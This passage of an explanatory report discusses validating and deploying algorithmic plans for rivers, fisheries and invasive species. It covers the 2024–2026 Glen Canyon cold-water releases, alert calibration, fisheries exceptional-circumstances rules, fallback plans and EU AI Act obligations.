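Crews carried out about 70 surveys in 2024 using electric current, nets, sonar, snorkelling and traces of DNA in the water. They found no bass born that year. Bass born in 2022 and 2023 grew only 8 or 9 millimetres between the autumns of 2023 and 2024. The 2022 group had grown about 25 millimetres the year before.

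The table compares the measured results with estimates for 2024 without the cold water:

| | With cold water | Estimated without |
|---|---|---|
| Days above 15.5°C at mile 61 | 29 | about 135 |
| Growth of young humpback chub per month | 7.6 mm | about 11.6 mm |
| Weight change of a 300-gram rainbow trout over four months | +1% | −6% |
| Electricity generated during the experiment | 727,000 MWh | 1,099,000 MWh |

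The temperature estimate is the most reliable. The river model's typical error was 0.45°C. Without cold water, the river had exceeded the limit on 156 days in 2022 and 152 in 2023.

The effect on bass is harder to establish because there was no second river to use as a control. Yackulic, Eppehimer and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference, Adaptive Management and Environmental Flows*, used models to forecast what would happen with and without the cold-water releases. The observed water quality, bass catch and fish growth matched the forecasts with the releases under a variety of assumptions. This supports the models, but it can't directly confirm their forecast of what would have happened without the releases.

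Removing bass from the river during 2024 and putting a net across the entrance to a backwater where they had gathered may also have helped. Bass are also harder to catch in cold water, which could explain part of the drop in numbers. Cold water is still the most plausible main cause, because bass had bred in both of the previous, warmer summers, and so many surveys using different methods are unlikely to have all missed a large new generation.

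The evidence on green sunfish, another invader, is mixed. Most surveys suggested that they bred less, but Arizona's standard monitoring has shown their numbers rising rapidly since 2022. Crews removed 25,161 of them from one backwater, nearly all under 10 centimetres long. Cooling the main river may have little effect on a backwater that is largely cut off from it.

Mihalevich and Hines conclude that the chub did not appear to suffer, because their growth was about average for the Grand Canyon and they stayed in good condition. But the same figures imply that the cold water slowed the growth of young chub by about a third. Keeping out a predator may justify this harm to the species the plan was meant to protect. Nobody assessed the effects on the other native fish, such as suckers and speckled dace.

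Replacing the lost electricity cost $18.97 million. The money came from a fund that also pays for maintaining the dams and power lines. The Western Area Power Administration (WAPA) postponed $6.8 million of capital projects, a kind of delay it had said was possible if the fund ran low. Judging success only by fish and electricity prices would leave out the added risk of equipment failure.

### Changing the plan, then dropping it

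The rule for ending the experiment had a flaw. Cold-water releases were supposed to continue until the river at mile 61 would stay below 15.5°C without them. By late October the river was cooling as it flowed downstream, so mile 61 was close to meeting the condition. But most of the bass lived just below the dam, where the water leaving the turbines had been warmer than 18°C for most of the month. Ending the releases once mile 61 met the condition could have given the bass a last chance to spawn.

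The managers consulted experts from five agencies, and experts from four were concerned. On November 6 the Interior Department's representative moved the target to the stretch just below the dam, and the releases continued for nearly two more weeks. The original rule relied on the right measurement, but it was taken in the wrong place for that time of year. Simulating the full season and checking temperatures along the whole river could have revealed this in advance.

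At an August 2025 meeting, the regional director, Wayne Pullan, credited the 2024 releases with preventing a new generation of bass and gaining time for longer-term measures (Bureau of Reclamation, 2025). *Two Years of Cool-Mix Flows* (Hammen, Mihalevich and colleagues, 2025) describes how the plan changed that year. Members of the dam's advisory programme ranked options with different target locations and end dates. Staff then scored the leading options by young bass's probability of survival and the hydropower that would be lost. They moved the target from mile 61 to mile 30, which required less cold water, and scheduled the releases to end after October 20.

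The 2025 releases began on August 3 because forecasts indicated that the river would be too warm. The Bureau of Reclamation's *‘Cool Mix’ flows resume at Glen Canyon Dam* records that managers paused them two days later, after sensor data showed that the river was still below the target temperature. The releases resumed on August 12. The previous year's forecast had been too late. In late June 2024, it put the first three-day breach in early July, but staff were still collecting the data by hand, and the next download showed that the breach had already happened. Managers installed real-time gauges after both experiences.

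Yackulic and Deemer (2026), in *Response of Smallmouth Bass and Other Species to Cool Mix*, report no confirmed young bass in 2025 either. The government still decided in August 2026 not to release cold water that year. Newsday reports that the river below the dam was about 20.5°C and had regularly exceeded the trigger for more than a month. But Lake Powell was only about 23 percent full, and officials cited the strain on hydropower. WAPA had estimated that a third year could cost as much as $40 million.

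Walton (2026) reports in *At Glen Canyon Dam, Trump Administration Privileges Hydropower over Ecosystems* that conditions in 2026 met the scientific thresholds for water releases from the dam to benefit the Grand Canyon's ecology and recreation, but the Trump administration decided against them.

The trial tested how cold water affected the fish, but the 2026 decision depended mainly on how much electricity the government was willing to give up, so it doesn't show that the cold water failed. No trial compared the releases with removal or barriers at a similar cost, so Matt Rice of the conservation group American Rivers overstated the evidence when he told the Associated Press that the releases had been proven the most effective way to limit the bass.

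No cold water was released in 2026, which may provide some of the missing evidence. If surveys find many young bass from that year, it will be more likely that the releases prevented them in 2024 and 2025. If they find few, the other measures may have mattered more than managers thought. The comparison will be imperfect because the lake was much lower in 2026 and the government also planned to expand removals.

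### How the trials compare

| Trial | Prediction made first | Comparison | Length | Effect on the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen Elizabeth, first test | yes, areas likely to have snares | past months | 1 month | a larger test followed |
| Queen Elizabeth, second test | yes, two risk groups | low-risk areas | 8 months | tests in other parks followed |
| Murchison Falls | yes, three risk groups | medium- and low-risk areas | 5 months | supported plans for wider use |
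| Srepok | yes, three risk groups | medium- and low-risk areas, with similar patrol effort | 4 months | supported plans for wider use |
| Glen Canyon flood, 1996 | yes, but wrong about the source of the sand | sandbars before and after | 1 week | later floods followed new supplies of sand |
| Glen Canyon cold water, 2024 | yes, no spawning below about 16°C | earlier years and a modelled river without cold water | 133 days | new target and end date in 2025, no releases in 2026 |

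The 1996 flood was the shortest of the six trials and its prediction was wrong, but it led to one of the clearest improvements in a plan. The prediction was specific enough to test, and the researchers had measured the sand closely enough to find out why it failed. None of the trials compared an algorithm's plan with one that experienced rangers or dam operators had drawn up for the same place and time, so they don't show how much the algorithms added.

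## Deciding on wider use and watching the plan afterwards

After the simulations and the pilot, a manager can adopt the plan everywhere, expand it in stages, revise and retest it, or reject it. Few environmental plans meet all three conditions that make full adoption reasonable: the plan stays within the agreed limits in every plausible model, the pilot's results matched predictions written down beforehand, and managers could undo a mistake.

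Expanding in stages suits a plan that passes its tests but might work differently in new places or cause harm slowly. Each stage is a larger pilot with its own controls and stopping rule. Revising a plan makes sense when testers know why it fails and have a fix to try. The best reason to reject a plan is that it fails irreversibly in a plausible model and nobody knows how to prevent the failure or detect it in time. A successful pilot does not outweigh that result, because rare failures are unlikely to occur during a short trial.

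Rejecting a plan leaves the old practice in place, so testers should run that practice through the same models. It may do worse than the new plan or even fail outright, as ICES's standard advice for Norway pout did.

### The decision file and the power to refuse

On Rat Island, crews spread bait at a different rate from the one in the risk assessment, and investigators later had to piece together the reasons from old emails. A decision file can prevent both problems if it records exactly what the approval covers. It should contain:

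- the version of the plan that the testers used, with its settings, its data needs and the conditions it assumes, such as a maximum bait rate
- the definitions of failure and the accepted risks, with the date on which managers agreed them
- the results from each model separately, including the worst ones
- the known ways in which the plan fails, and which of them remain after repairs
- the people consulted about side effects, and the possible harms that nobody measured
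- the pilot's results beside the predictions made before it
- the monitoring programme, the alert levels, the fallback plan and the budget for each

Few decision-makers will read all of this. In *Improving communication*, Miller, Anganuzzi and colleagues advise scientists to start with a few key findings and add technical detail only when someone asks for it. The full results should still be available. They also warn against simplifying so much that a result sounds more certain than it is. This advice is the shared opinion of a group of fisheries experts, who did not test it against other ways of presenting results.

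Miller and colleagues also describe who does what in the international tuna commissions. A small modelling team runs the tests, and a scientific committee reviews each major technical step. Scientists, managers and the fishing industry discuss the results in a separate group. The commissioners, who represent governments, set the objectives and make the final choice.

This arrangement separates the people who build a plan from those who judge it, and other fields could copy it. Reviewers should be able to withhold approval without losing their jobs or funding, and should give their reasons in writing. People whom the plan would harm also need a way to refuse it, or at least to force a review. The power to pause a plan should go to someone closer to the river or forest, because a committee that meets once a year cannot react quickly to a warning.

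### Testing a revised plan

Once a plan is revised, its old results no longer apply. But retesting gives a bad plan another chance to pass by luck. In the earlier example, the reservoir plan wrongly passed the town's test in about one in five batches of 1,000 rollouts. If the manager makes five revisions that change nothing important and runs a new batch for each, the chance that at least one version passes is about two in three.

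Requiring the 95 percent upper bound to be below the limit helps, but a plan exactly at the limit still has about a 5 percent chance of passing one test and a 23 percent chance of passing at least one of five. Using a 99 percent bound in all five tests lowers the chance of passing at least one to about 5 percent. Managers should therefore decide beforehand how many attempts to allow.

Some tests should also stay hidden from the planners until the revised plan is final. Rerunning the validation model with new random weather is not enough, because planners who have seen that model can adjust the plan to its assumptions. An independent team could withhold a whole model, perhaps one that represents drought or fish movement differently, and use it once. Few agencies can afford many such models, so it is better not to use one on an early draft.

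### An autonomy contract

Monitoring continues the validation, because each year's results can be compared with the models' predictions. It can also warn that the plan is likely to fail in this particular case. Guyer and Dietterich propose an "autonomy contract" to provide such warnings. The system carries out its plan without supervision, but at every step it estimates the probability of meeting the user's target. If the estimate falls below an agreed level, the system must alert the user while there is still time to act. In their invasive species example, the manager could respond by asking for a larger budget.

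The target is a range for some final result, such as a lake's level at the end of summer. A prediction model estimates F̂(y | x), the probability that the result will be y or lower given the current state x. Such models are often overconfident, so the method corrects them:

1. Run the plan many times in a simulator. Use some of the runs to train a separate prediction model for each time step.
2. Take n other runs for calibration. For each one, calculate αᵢ = F̂(yᵢ | xᵢ), where yᵢ is the result that actually occurred. If the model were perfect, these values would spread evenly between 0 and 1.
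3. In the live run, calculate F̂ at the top and bottom of the target range. Count the calibration values below each, and call these counts k⁺ and k⁻.
4. Use (k⁺ − k⁻ − 1) / (n + 1) as a cautious estimate of the probability of meeting the target.

For example, suppose the model gives a 2 percent chance that the lake will end below the target range and a 90 percent chance that it will end below the top of the range, which leaves an 88 percent chance of meeting the target. But of 99 calibration values, 5 are below 0.02 and only 80 are below 0.90. The corrected estimate is (80 − 5 − 1) / 100, or 74 percent. If the agreed level is 80 percent, the manager gets an alert that the uncorrected model would not have given.

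Guyer and Dietterich tested this on the simplified tamarisk problem. They simulated 10,000 runs, with 2,500 for training the models, 2,500 for calibration and 5,000 for testing, and repeated this with five random divisions of the runs. The target was the range that held the middle 80 percent of total costs. Forecast probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by only 0.4 percentage points on average. Prediction intervals from the same method, meant to contain 80 percent of results, contained 79.89 percent.

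The probabilities were therefore very accurate, but the experiment did not test whether alerts would come early enough or whether a larger budget would rescue a failing run. Guyer and Dietterich also did not compare the method with the uncorrected model, so it is unclear how much the correction helped. In some runs the probability jumped when a native tree died and the total cost was already near the edge of the target range. A manager would have to decide whether to act on such a jump or wait for the next reading.

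The alert level should depend on the cost of acting. If an intervention costs $1 million and reliably prevents a $10 million loss, it is worthwhile when the chance of failure exceeds 10 percent. At a 10 percent risk, about nine in ten interventions will turn out to have been unnecessary. Managers should know this beforehand so that they don't start ignoring the alerts.

### Outside the calibrated range

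Like the prediction bands for whole runs, these estimates are reliable only if the live run comes from the same process as the calibration runs. Otherwise, an alert may not go off when it is needed. Suppose the reservoir manager calibrates the alerts with independent years and sets them to go off below 80 percent. With a full reservoir, the estimated chance of ten years without a shortage is 92 percent. After a dry first year it falls to 83 percent, so there is no alert.

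If droughts persist, the true chance at that point is only 50 percent. The next year has a 40 percent chance of being dry, and another dry year would cause a shortage without earlier warning. The manager could reduce this danger by calculating the probability in every plausible model and acting on the lowest. Some conditions would still be missing from every model, so someone has to check separately whether the real system still resembles the tested ones.

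### Exceptional circumstances in fisheries

When fisheries bodies adopt a catch rule, they attach a check for situations outside the range of scenarios in which scientists tested it. The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC) calls these situations "exceptional circumstances", and they may justify suspending or changing the rule and running new simulations. WCPFC's *Conservation and Management Measure on a Management Procedure* (2025), which covers South Pacific albacore, makes the monitoring programme and the exceptional-circumstances procedure formal parts of the adopted plan, alongside the formula for setting catches.

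The rules for southern bluefin tuna are unusually detailed. CCSBT's *Metarules for the Cape Town Procedure* sets out three regular reviews:

| How often | What the scientists examine | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | survey results, catch rates, changes in fishing, catches above the limit | whether exceptional circumstances exist |
| Every three years | a full assessment of the stock | whether the stock is far outside the simulated range |
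| Every six years | the procedure's performance | whether to keep it or develop a new one |

Possible triggers include a catch rate or genetic-tagging estimate outside the range that held 95 percent of simulated values, a lack of the data needed to calculate a catch limit, and new knowledge that would noticeably change the operating models.

After a trigger, the scientific committee judges how serious the problem is and advises the commission, which decides what to do, including whether to change the catch limit. The committee's advice may be only to collect more data or carry out a review. If the limit looks too high, the commission can treat it as a maximum and cut it by a percentage based on an urgent new assessment, or it can treat the limit as a minimum if it looks too low. Developing a replacement procedure takes two to three years, and the old one normally stays in use in the meantime.

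In 2012, the aerial survey of young fish gave a very low result, at the edge of the tested range. The scientists looked at other evidence and recommended no change to the catch limit, because the procedure had coped with low numbers of young fish in the simulations. They asked for further analysis the next year. After the survey ended, they invoked the rules to recommend genetic tagging and a new procedure, again without overriding the catch limit.

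CCSBT records no case in which the scientists recommended overriding the limit from the earlier procedure, even when they found exceptional circumstances. This may mean that the original tests were broad enough, or that the committee was reluctant to intervene. Some triggers should occur by chance. If the models are right and the catch rate and the tagging estimate vary independently, at least one will fall outside its 95 percent range about one year in ten, so cutting the limit automatically after every trigger would cause many unnecessary changes.

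CCSBT warns that its rules for exceptional circumstances are not a way to make small adjustments to the catch limit, but they set no numerical threshold between a serious problem and a minor one. Because the decision is left to judgement, a government that dislikes a cut could argue that circumstances are exceptional. Publishing the scientists' advice before the commissioners meet would make this harder.

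Other bodies have followed at different speeds. ICCAT (2021) adopted its North Atlantic albacore procedure and the exceptional-circumstances protocol in the same decision. Its scientists check for such circumstances every year, and according to ICCAT's *NALB MSE*, nobody has invoked the protocol since 2022. For tropical tuna in the eastern Pacific, *Exceptional Circumstances* (Valero, Maunder and Aires-da-Silva, 2025) lists candidate triggers but no agreed definition.

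### Fallback plans

An alert is useful only if the manager can take a better action in response. A self-driving car can often pull over and wait, but an ecosystem keeps changing when management stops. If managers on Macquarie Island had abandoned the baiting after the bird deaths of 2010, the surviving rabbits and rats would have multiplied, and the bird deaths would have brought no lasting benefit.

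A fallback is therefore a plan in its own right, and testers should run it through the same models. Suppose the reservoir's manager adds this rule: in any year that begins with 1 unit or less in storage, release 1 unit to the town and nothing to the wetland. The table shows the chance of each outcome within ten years, starting with a full reservoir after a normal year:

| | Town runs out, independent years | Town runs out, persistent droughts | Wetland misses a year, independent years | Wetland misses a year, persistent droughts |
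|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan, town served first | 1.4% | 8.5% | 8.4% | 20.9% |
| Plan with fallback | 0.8% | 7.9% | 61% | 46% |

If years are independent, the fallback brings the town's risk below the 1 percent limit. The wetland's chance of missing three or more years is 5.3 percent, which is also below its limit of 10 percent. But if droughts persist, the fallback hardly helps the town. Three dry years in a row still empty the reservoir, because the fallback saves no water until the first dry year is over. The manager should revise the plan again, perhaps by arranging to buy water or by saving some before storage falls so low.

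The old way of managing the system is often the natural fallback, but it may no longer work if the river has changed or the staff who knew how to run the dam by hand have left. An agency can check by running the old method for a few days each year. It also needs money in reserve, since the cold-water releases at Glen Canyon stopped in 2026 largely because of the cost of the lost electricity.

### Legal duties in the European Union

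The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. The Act's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* explains that these include safety components in the supply of water, because a failure could endanger many people. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, a component counts as a safety component if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only improves performance or convenience does not count unless its failure would be dangerous.

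The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples from draft guidelines of which AI systems are high-risk. An AI pressure sensor for drinking water and a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water are both high-risk. A system that forecasts electricity demand to optimise the grid is not, because other equipment handles safety. By the same reasoning, a planner that controls a town's water supply could be high-risk, while one that picks the most profitable hours for hydropower probably would not be if separate controls kept people safe.

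The definition of a safety component does not mention ecosystems. If a dam planner supplied a town safely but wiped out the river's fish, the loss of the fish would not make it a safety component. A fishing quota set by machine learning falls outside the water-supply category. Environmental law still applies to both.

As of December 2026, most of the high-risk duties have not yet taken effect:

| Date | What applies |
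|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | most of the Act, including the rules for testing in real conditions |
| 2 December 2027 | duties for high-risk systems in listed uses, including water supply |
| 2 August 2028 | duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

National authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that enforcement depends on member states having set up those authorities. Organisations that use AI must already take steps to improve their staff's understanding of it. Other high-risk systems that are in use before the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. The provider must then meet all the requirements, including a formal assessment, so a major revision can make retesting a legal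 duty. It is less clear whether retraining a plan on each year's data would count as a significant change.

Article 60 of the EU AI Act governs trials of high-risk AI systems in real conditions before they go on the market. The provider needs a testing plan and the authority's approval, although the trial counts as approved if the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, unless national law rules this out. Qualified people must oversee the trial. After a serious incident, the provider must reduce the danger immediately or suspend the trial, and is liable for any damage under ordinary liability laws.

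Two of the conditions fit environmental trials badly. A trial can last six months, with one extension of up to six more, which is too short for most ecological effects to appear. People must also be able to effectively reverse and disregard the system's decisions. An operator can disregard a proposed water release but can't reverse it once the water has gone downstream, so a trial at a dam would probably need a person to approve each release beforehand.
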